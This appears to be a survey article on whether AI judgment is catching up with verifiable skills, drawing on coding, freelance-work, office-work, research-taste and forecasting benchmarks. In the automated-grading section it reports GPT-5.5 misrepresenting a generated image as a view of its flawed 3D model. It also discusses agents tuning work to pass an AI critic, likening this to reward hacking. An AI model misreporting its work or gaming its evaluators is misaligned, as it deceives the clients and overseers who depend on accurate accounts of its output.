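Nobody appears to have published a comparable human review of models from the second half of 2026. The newest model in METR's maintainer study dates from September 2025, and METR cautions that later models might perform differently.

The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition released in June 2026. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed what a change would need before they would merge it. Tests check some of these criteria, and an LLM judge checks others. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

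One task shows what such criteria can catch. The maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

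Opus 4.8 had the best scores at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The 34.3% is not comparable to the 33% that models averaged with METR's maintainers, because FrontierCode's tasks are much harder and no maintainer looked at the models' answers. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

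FrontierCode doesn't yet offer a reliable trend either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so scores from different versions shouldn't be treated as one trend. Cognition has also invited all model developers to use the benchmark. If they start training on similar criteria, rising scores will raise the same doubt as any rubric reward, and only new human reviews will show whether maintainers like the code better.

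The number of AI-written changes that real projects merge doesn't show whether human reviewers think the software is improving, because many changes are merged without human review. Amplifying, which tracks agents' public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents in more established projects in July and August 2026 and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer.

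## Are agents catching up on freelance and professional work?

Agents are improving quickly at freelance work, even when people judge the results. On the main benchmark of freelance projects, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Larger budgets and better scaffolds explain some of the rise. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes whole jobs hard to check, but it includes models from late 2026, which are newer than any covered by the human reviews of AI-written software.

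### A benchmark made of past commissions

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 projects. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished product. The work includes architecture, product design, animation, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

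An agent receives the brief and the files and submits its work. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The researchers tried writing a rubric for each project but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Training on rubrics has the same weakness, as the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study showed. Judging the work as a whole avoids this problem, but the result depends on how closely the evaluators look. The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison.

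The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems, because nearly all the early AI work was bad and bad work is easy to agree about. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex, so verdicts on newer models may be less certain.

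### From six projects to 99

The table shows the best results at launch and some later ones. The project counts follow from the published rates.

| Model | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
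| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), says US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so evaluators probably finished the remaining projects later. The difference is much smaller than the sampling error of about 5 points either way.

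Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes the November scores from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the gain large and important, and thinks it shows that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. A rise from 38 projects to 99 is far too large to be luck. But Hinchcliffe doesn't say in his summary of the scores who graded the work or how much each model could spend. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, normally organises human grading for the benchmark. If an automated judge graded these runs instead, the true rate could be less than half as high.

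An agent could match human freelancers without reaching an automation rate of 100%. If evaluators compared the work of two equally good freelancers, each would do at least as well as the other on at least half the projects, so parity might be somewhere above 50%. The freelancers may have sold the researchers their better work, though, which would make parity harder to reach. Nobody appears to have measured how a second freelancer would score, although METR's software study had a similar human baseline.

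Agents are catching up if they are improving faster at freelance work than they did at checkable work from a similar starting level. The odds of success on the freelance projects rose about 27-fold in just over a year. On the IKEA furniture test, which is easy to verify, the odds rose about tenfold in ten months, or roughly 16-fold a year. So agents may have improved slightly faster at freelance work than at this one checkable task. But the same gain in ability may raise the odds more on one benchmark than on the other, and the conditions of the freelance test changed during the year.

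### How much of the rise is the model?

The agents tested in July 2026 had much more favorable test conditions than those tested at launch. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the launch budget, and Brand and Burnham (2026) give the original time limit in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI.

| Condition | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
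| Time limit | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Installed software | little that suited the work | more than 30 professional applications |
| Separate critic agent | no | yes |

The longer time limit and additional software probably explain little of the rise on their own. Brand and Burnham report that the team had already made both changes before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

Fable 5's larger budget is also less of an advantage than it looks, because the model costs more per token and the Center for AI Safety set both limits high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, so most of the difference between their scores (15.8% and 8.3%) probably comes from the model.

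The critic agent is harder to discount. It opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results but doesn't say by how much. A rough upper estimate of the new scaffold's effect comes from Opus 4.8, which scored twice as high as Opus 4.6 had in an earlier scaffold. If the new scaffold caused that whole increase and helped Fable 5 equally, Fable 5 would have scored about 8% without it, still three times the best score at launch. Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold would measure the effect directly.

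The critic also matters for Greenblatt's argument that agents do best when they can check their own work as they go. The Center for AI Safety observes that agents tend to overrate their output. If a second agent can find faults the first one missed, some open-ended work becomes easier to check in progress, without any new training.

However, many of those faults have little to do with taste. In the original study, 35.7% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A critic can catch such mistakes without knowing what good animation looks like. But the most common problem, poor quality, affected 45.6% of submissions and does take judgment to fix.

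There are also signs that the quality of agents' work is improving. One project asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone, and Fable 5's version is much better than earlier models' attempts. But the Center for AI Safety still considers it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. A client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 submissions that the center published as examples. None of this improvement shows up in the automation rate, but it does show up in the benchmark's other measure, an Elo score based on comparing two agents' work. Newer models already ranked higher on that measure at launch, when almost every project failed.

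AI companies could also raise their scores by training on similar projects. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which protects against leaks. But they paid freelancers an average of $41 for each past project, so a company could buy 10,000 for around $400,000 and use the finished work as reference answers in rubric training. The resulting gains would be real for freelance work but might not extend to jobs for which nobody can buy examples.

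### Automated grading exaggerated the progress

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge to see whether it could do the grading. The judge was an agent that opened both pieces of work in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its acceptance rate for four older models roughly matched the human rate, then used the same threshold on two newer models.

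| Models | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. But it ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute ability. That conclusion holds for comparing models, but not for measuring how fast they are improving. Human evaluators found that the success rate roughly doubled between the older models and the newer ones, while by the judge's scores it rose about sixfold. Using the judge to measure the lag would have shown a dramatic catch-up that mostly hadn't happened,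 and checking the judge against older models would not have revealed the problem.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because grading this work takes the same computer skills that agents lack. For a project that called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted a misshapen, untextured model and an attractive picture from an image generator, which it claimed was a view of that model. A grader has to open and inspect the model to notice the deception.

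The critic agent may be another cause. The newer models revised their work until an AI critic approved it, and the older ones apparently did not. An AI judge could miss the same flaws as the critic, so work that passed one would tend to pass the other, even if a client would reject it. This would resemble reward hacking, but it would happen while the agent works instead of during training. Grading work that the same models produced with and without the critic would test this.

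OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. The benchmark's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR calculates time horizons on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. When success rates are flat, the slope *β* in METR's formula is close to zero, and the formula gives no meaningful time horizon.

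One reason may be that jobs take a long time for different reasons in different trades. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that the multimedia ones take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details. A 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. Software can do much of this manual work in minutes, but the agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

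Success rates may still fall as projects get longer within a single category of work. If the long projects happen to be in categories that suit AI, combining all the categories could hide that decline. The three models tested in July had only 73 successes in total, too few to examine the 23 categories separately.

The result weakens one common way of estimating buffer time, because agents don't master mixed professional tasks in order of length. The method assumes that agents can do a day's work now and that the horizon doubles every few months, then counts the doublings left before they can do month-long projects that need judgment. But an agent may be able to do a 60-hour project before it can do a particular one-hour job, so short tasks that agents still fail are as informative as long ones.

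### High scores on office work

GDPval gives a very different impression of professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote the tasks, which take people an average of seven hours and mostly involve research and writing. For example, one task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment manufacturer, and another is to write up an insurance investigation. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

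In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described AI as near human parity on this kind of task. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham. The best score on the freelance projects was then 4%.

Both benchmarks rely on people comparing AI work with a professional's, so human judging alone can't explain the 70-point difference, and the kind of work must matter a great deal. Language models produce text and spreadsheets easily, but many of the freelance projects require them to interpret images and sound and to use design software. Low scores on those projects partly reflect weak perception and computer skills, and a rising score may reflect improvement in those skills more than in taste.

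Human-graded GDPval scores for the leading models of late 2026 do not appear to be public. Recent comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version that the AI testing company Artificial Analysis runs on only GDPval's 220 public tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares two models' answers at a time, and these comparisons determine each model's Elo score. The answers aren't compared with human work, so the score can't show how often a model matches a professional.

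A rising GDPval-AA score therefore means an AI judge prefers the newer models' work, and the failure of the freelance judge is a good reason not to infer more from it. The two benchmarks also rank the newest models differently. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 is still ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high on the freelance projects. The office tasks may now be too easy to show the difference between the two models, or the AI judge may prefer Opus's style.

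Some tests of professional work have answers that are much easier to check. APEX-Agents, from the training-data company Mercor, gives agents tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a language model grades the results against a list of specific facts. The top score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later showed 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The later score appears to come from a revised version of the test, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

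Agents' Last Exam also covers a wide range of professions, and its tasks have checkable outcomes. Higher scores on it show that agents can do more kinds of professional work when success is well defined. They are weak evidence of better judgment, but they could be used as the easy-to-verify side of a comparison with the freelance projects. If agents took less time to go from 10% to 40% on the freelance projects than on Agents' Last Exam, that would be some evidence that the lag was shrinking. The 10% and 40% exam scores would have to come from the same version of the exam.

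The choice of occupations is another difficulty. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Its own benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on fields where the researchers expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. Their concern is economic value, but the criticism applies even more strongly to buffer time, because an agent that writes excellent property listings is no closer to directing AI research.

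### Single commissions and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham object that the tasks in all these benchmarks are too self-contained to represent whole jobs. GDPval and the freelance benchmark give the agent everything it needs and nothing irrelevant, though APEX-Agents adds unrelated files that the agent must sort through. The agent works from one fixed set of instructions and submits one result, whereas an employee asks what the client meant, shows a draft and adjusts the work. The tasks are also isolated from a company's policies, strategy and other projects.

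They therefore expect that even agents with very high scores would change how people work without replacing them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. This objection is weaker for freelance work, where an outsider often does start with only a brief and some files.

The freelance benchmark also leaves out some of the work that is hardest to verify. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring; jobs that depend on a team, such as project management; and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A trained person can judge each remaining project in about 11 minutes by comparing it with a good example. Rapid progress on these projects is therefore good evidence about work that a person has to judge, but much weaker evidence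 about work with slow or disputed results.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but every piece of work would still have needed revision or been unacceptable. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or learning from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, where a staff designer had made a simple one.

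Newer models have not changed that result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted Epoch's tasks and none met the employee standard. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the freelance projects.

The two results are compatible if much of the remaining difficulty lies in knowing what a particular organisation wants. But Epoch's standard may also be stricter, because it requires work to meet every criterion, which a new employee's first draft might not do either. Epoch already leaves basic charts to AI because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right first time. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation, so the average score now excludes one of the clearest cases of AI catching up.

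## Is AI's research judgment catching up with its research engineering?

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work included planning research, which matters more for buffer time than charts or office reports do. AI research takes both engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, and judgment about which experiments are worth running. Agents already do much of the engineering. If they could also choose good experiments, they could build better AI systems, which would choose even better experiments, and AI development would speed itself up. Computing power is scarce, so a researcher who needs half as much experimentation to find the same improvement gets there in half the time.

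The best models now seem to choose experiments at least as well as experts do when each experiment gives a quick score. In the most careful test so far, however, they do little better than chance at judging whole research proposals. Models trained on records of past research do much better, but it's unclear how much of what they learn is judgment.

### Choosing experiments when the score comes quickly

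*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark sets the problem in advance, so it tests only the last two skills.

1. The model under test reads a problem, such as choosing training data for a language model, and describes an experiment in words.
2. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the score.
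3. The model interprets the result and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing time.

Because everyone gets the same coder, differences in engineering skill shouldn't affect the result. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, took the same test without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks, and the better attempt set the standard. A model's compute multiplier is then

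multiplier = (computing time the expert needs to reach a score) / (computing time the model needs to reach it).

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Whether this is a dramatic acceleration depends on the measure. Relative to the experts, the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because scores improve more slowly as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that does about 5% better at every stage reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. The multiplier matters to a company short of computing power, but rapid growth in the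 multiplier doesn't mean that the models' ideas have suddenly become much better.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. An agent can make a mediocre guess, see the score and correct course. Greenblatt found agents strongest in this situation. Someone choosing what to include in a training run that takes months gets few chances to correct course.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict, without feedback, how each of 269 proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its *R*², the share of the variation in its predictions that the real outcomes explain, was 0.49. Under a simple statistical model, the idea a predictor ranks highest in a long list yields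 a fraction √*R*² of the gain from the best idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest model.

This foresight is useful but limited. Every model underestimated large effects, so the predictions would be least helpful for spotting a rare breakthrough. The direction of an effect was probably also easier to guess than in real research, because Bansal and colleagues had requested that half of the changes make the score worse. Researchers normally choose between ideas that are all supposed to help.

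### Do models prefer the proposals that researchers prefer?

Research proposals can rarely be scored quickly. Much AI safety research, for example, is about how future systems will behave, and nobody can check predictions about those systems yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore tested whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers do.

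1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals written by people and worked out questions that might have prompted them. The team added some of its own and kept 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote many new proposals in answer to these questions. After several rounds of filtering, mostly by the same model, 135 remained.
3. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, working alone.
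4. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. The team kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time. Among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, the figure was 68%, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the final 92 pairs. Some disagreements came from misreading, but more careful reading won't settle the largest groups, which came from different expectations about what would work and different views of how much importance, novelty and tractability should count.

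Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best agents at the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 60% is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because with 19 models tested, the luckiest would score close to 60% even if none of their preferences were related to the researchers'. One reason to think Fable 5 wasn't just lucky is that its agreement with the researchers rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

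Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Researchers agreed on about 79% of such pairs before the team limited repeats, so the gap there may be only 10 points. Together with Fable 5's overall score, the 69% implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although their instructions said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the models' shortfall may therefore come from a bias that developers could fix fairly easily.

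Critics of the comparison object that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. This is a serious objection because the researchers barely agreed with each other until they had talked. The team replied that a reasoning model should make more efficient use of extra thinking time than of a staged discussion, and that Fable 5 did improve with more thinking time. They accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Nobody has shown whether a discussion between models would close the gap.

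The way the team made the proposals may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had already removed the proposals it considered weak, so the remaining differences in quality were ones it tended to miss, and similar models might miss them too.

A larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. The benchmark measures agreement with ten researchers, and a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right.

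### Learning taste from records

Researchers don't know whether an idea will work when they choose it, but the results are often on record a few years later. A developer can give a model two old research ideas without their results, ask which one did better, and check its answer automatically. This makes part of research judgment easy to verify, so developers can train models on it as they do on mathematics.

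Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. Training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy at predicting the better method from about 51% to 77% on 1,585 test pairs that included newer work. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). The gap is only seven pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a prediction. Still, experts who predict results no better than chance are a doubtful standard for research taste, which is another reason to be careful with agreement scores like those in TASTE.

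Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training, a model with only 8 billion parameters chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. (Both teams counted an answer as right only if the model chose the same idea with the order reversed, so a fresh coin toss each time would score 25%. Untrained models may therefore have had more skill than a score near 50% suggests.)

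The small model had no advantage on benchmarks outside language processing, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. This fits Greenblatt's view that taste transfers poorly between fields. However, another version of the trained model did well on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which also come from several areas of AI.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published papers to short pitches without methods, results or names. They trained small models to predict from these pitches which of four journal tiers had published each paper. In management research, they compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

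| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, average | 36.2% |
| Editors' majority vote, without ties | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The leading models do very badly in this table, but much of their trouble was with the rating scale. Six of the 11 never put a paper in the bottom tier. When asked only which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time without special training. Training raised GPT-4.1's score on this task from 76.0% to 84.3%. So training taught the models more about where journals draw the lines between tiers than about which of two ideas journals prefer.

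### What these models may be learning instead

A model may predict recorded results well without having learned which ideas are good. Newer methods usually beat older ones on leaderboards, so a model can score well by recognising which idea sounds newer. Mule and colleagues found that nearly all their trained versions favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version's written reasoning often consisted only of the claim that an idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates. Wen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in their system and didn't find it. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't sway the system's predictions either.

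A journal's prestige is only a rough guide to the quality of its papers, so the journal models may take other shortcuts, such as learning which topics are in fashion and how authors in top journals frame a question. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to short statements, one small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although a larger model kept most of its accuracy. Standards also change, and a model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 placed about 50% too many recent papers in the top tier. Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit journals' bias towards incremental work, which would be a serious fault in a model that chose research directions.

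In all three studies, unlike in mathematics, the models did best on the main test when they were trained to give a verdict without reasoning first, so it is hard to find out what they learned by asking them. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) looked at untrained models that do explain their verdicts. It found that in finance and accounting, the models' scores for a paper's correctness help predict whether a leading journal will publish it, but their scores for originality and significance don't.

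Citations are a less promising record because papers also gain them through fame and fashion. In TastyBench, a small test from 2025, the leading models did badly at identifying which of 38 reinforcement learning papers had gathered citations fastest.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested research judgment against laboratory results by asking models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time in both cases. A laboratory could therefore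 use experts' confidence, but not these models', to help decide which experiments to skip.

AI companies have the best records of AI research, including the failed experiments that published papers usually leave out. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Amazon, 2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that giving a model such records could improve its ranking of new experiments more than switching to another model. AI's judgment about AI research may therefore catch up sooner than its judgment in fields with less complete records, and outsiders might not notice at first. However, these records help least with research directions that nobody has tried.

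### When people carry out the ideas

Ratings of ideas are much easier to collect than results, but they can be badly wrong. Chenglei Si and colleagues showed this in two stages. In the first, described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), experts rated AI and human ideas about language models without knowing their source and judged the AI ideas more novel. The comparison was uneven because the AI system generated many ideas and selected the best, while each person contributed one.

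In the second stage, researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, and reviewers rated the finished projects blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives their average effectiveness ratings.

| Source of the idea | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| People | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead and finished behind the human ideas. The study shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because the final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The ideas date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, but any study that rates only proposals could overrate ideas in the same way.

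In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), experts rated AI and human plans for eight projects as comparable overall, but preferred the human plan in five. The AI plans did best where the human plan was weak, so the average partly reflects how much effort each person made. AI reviewers favoured the AI plans, so an LLM judge may not be a reliable substitute for the experts.

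*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is the closest there is to a study of finished work by models from late 2026. Six models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each read seven new papers on language processing. They proposed small follow-up experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank.

The models proposed 415 experiments, and AI auditors considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were worse at choosing between their own proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. The number of worthwhile experiments is uncertain because the auditors, also AI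 models, may share the proposing models' blind spots. Shared blind spots are less likely to explain the weak ranking, since they should have made the models and auditors agree more.

AI systems can also write whole papers, but most published ratings of these papers come from other models. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer rated papers by The AI Scientist higher with each newer model used in the system. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI and human papers in economics. A small Google model gave the AI papers 3.84 out of 5 for execution and the human papers 4.38. The two groups were nearly equal on robustness checks, which follow a standard procedure, and furthest apart on explaining why an effect occurs and where else it would hold. We would expect this pattern if judgment lags behind engineering, but a small model is a weak judge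 of economic explanations.

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats Si and colleagues' second stage with current models and gives humans and AI equal budgets for generating and selecting ideas. In such a study, human researchers would carry out the ideas from both, and experts would judge the finished work blind.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can handle well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

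Most of the definition concerns engineering. If a task is well defined, someone has already decided what to do and probably how to recognise success. The intern still needs some judgment to make the many small choices in a few days of work, but a person makes the large ones.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure is the agents' total running time divided into eight-hour days, so a day spent on a hopeless idea counts as much as a day spent on a breakthrough. The median researcher's use of more than $600 of AI a day also measures only the amount of AI used. The number of experiments per researcher has reached a record too, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown, and the count doesn't measure how well the experiments were chosen.

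Other figures come closer to measuring judgment. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI could count only tasks with a clear outcome, which leaves out the work that is hardest to judge. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might correct a bad decision or just supply a missing file, so a falling intervention rate would be only a rough sign of better judgment.

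OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this is weaker evidence, because a decision that commits a team for months can fit in one sentence. Other companies seem to be in a similar position. Kanke notes that METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any company relied on agents to choose its research directions or allocate its budget.

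Companies may leave research decisions to people out of caution even after agents become good at making them, so who makes the decisions is an imperfect sign of who has better judgment. A company could test this by recording whether a person or an agent proposed each experiment, hiding this from the managers who choose what to run, and comparing how often each group's proposals led to improvements the company kept.

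## Do AI systems show better strategic judgment and forecasting?

AI systems now forecast real events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, who were still clearly ahead in mid-2025. Their record is much weaker when they make the decisions themselves, such as in running a business.

A strategy is a plan for reaching a goal when the situation is uncertain and other people have plans of their own. It can take years to find out whether a strategy worked, and by then developers have replaced the model that proposed it. Luck also makes skill hard to measure. Suppose one manager's decisions work out 60% of the time and another's 50%. After ten decisions each, the weaker manager will have done at least as well as the stronger one about 40% of the time, and it would take nearly 400 decisions each to tell them apart reliably. Results also depend on how quickly rivals respond. A price cut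 that wins customers this month may win none once competitors match it.

Researchers can't rerun history to see how a different plan would have turned out, so they measure parts of strategic judgment. They score forecasts, put models in charge of simulated businesses, or ask experts to rate plans.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is easier to grade than strategic judgment because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions, and he found that they were barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters, and AI forecasts are usually compared with theirs.

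The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²,

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a company will file to go public by March. If it files, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Answering 50% scores 0.25 either way.

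Forecasters get the best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30, where lower is better. Because 0.21 is the best expected score on such questions, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets a mediocre score when events are hard to predict.

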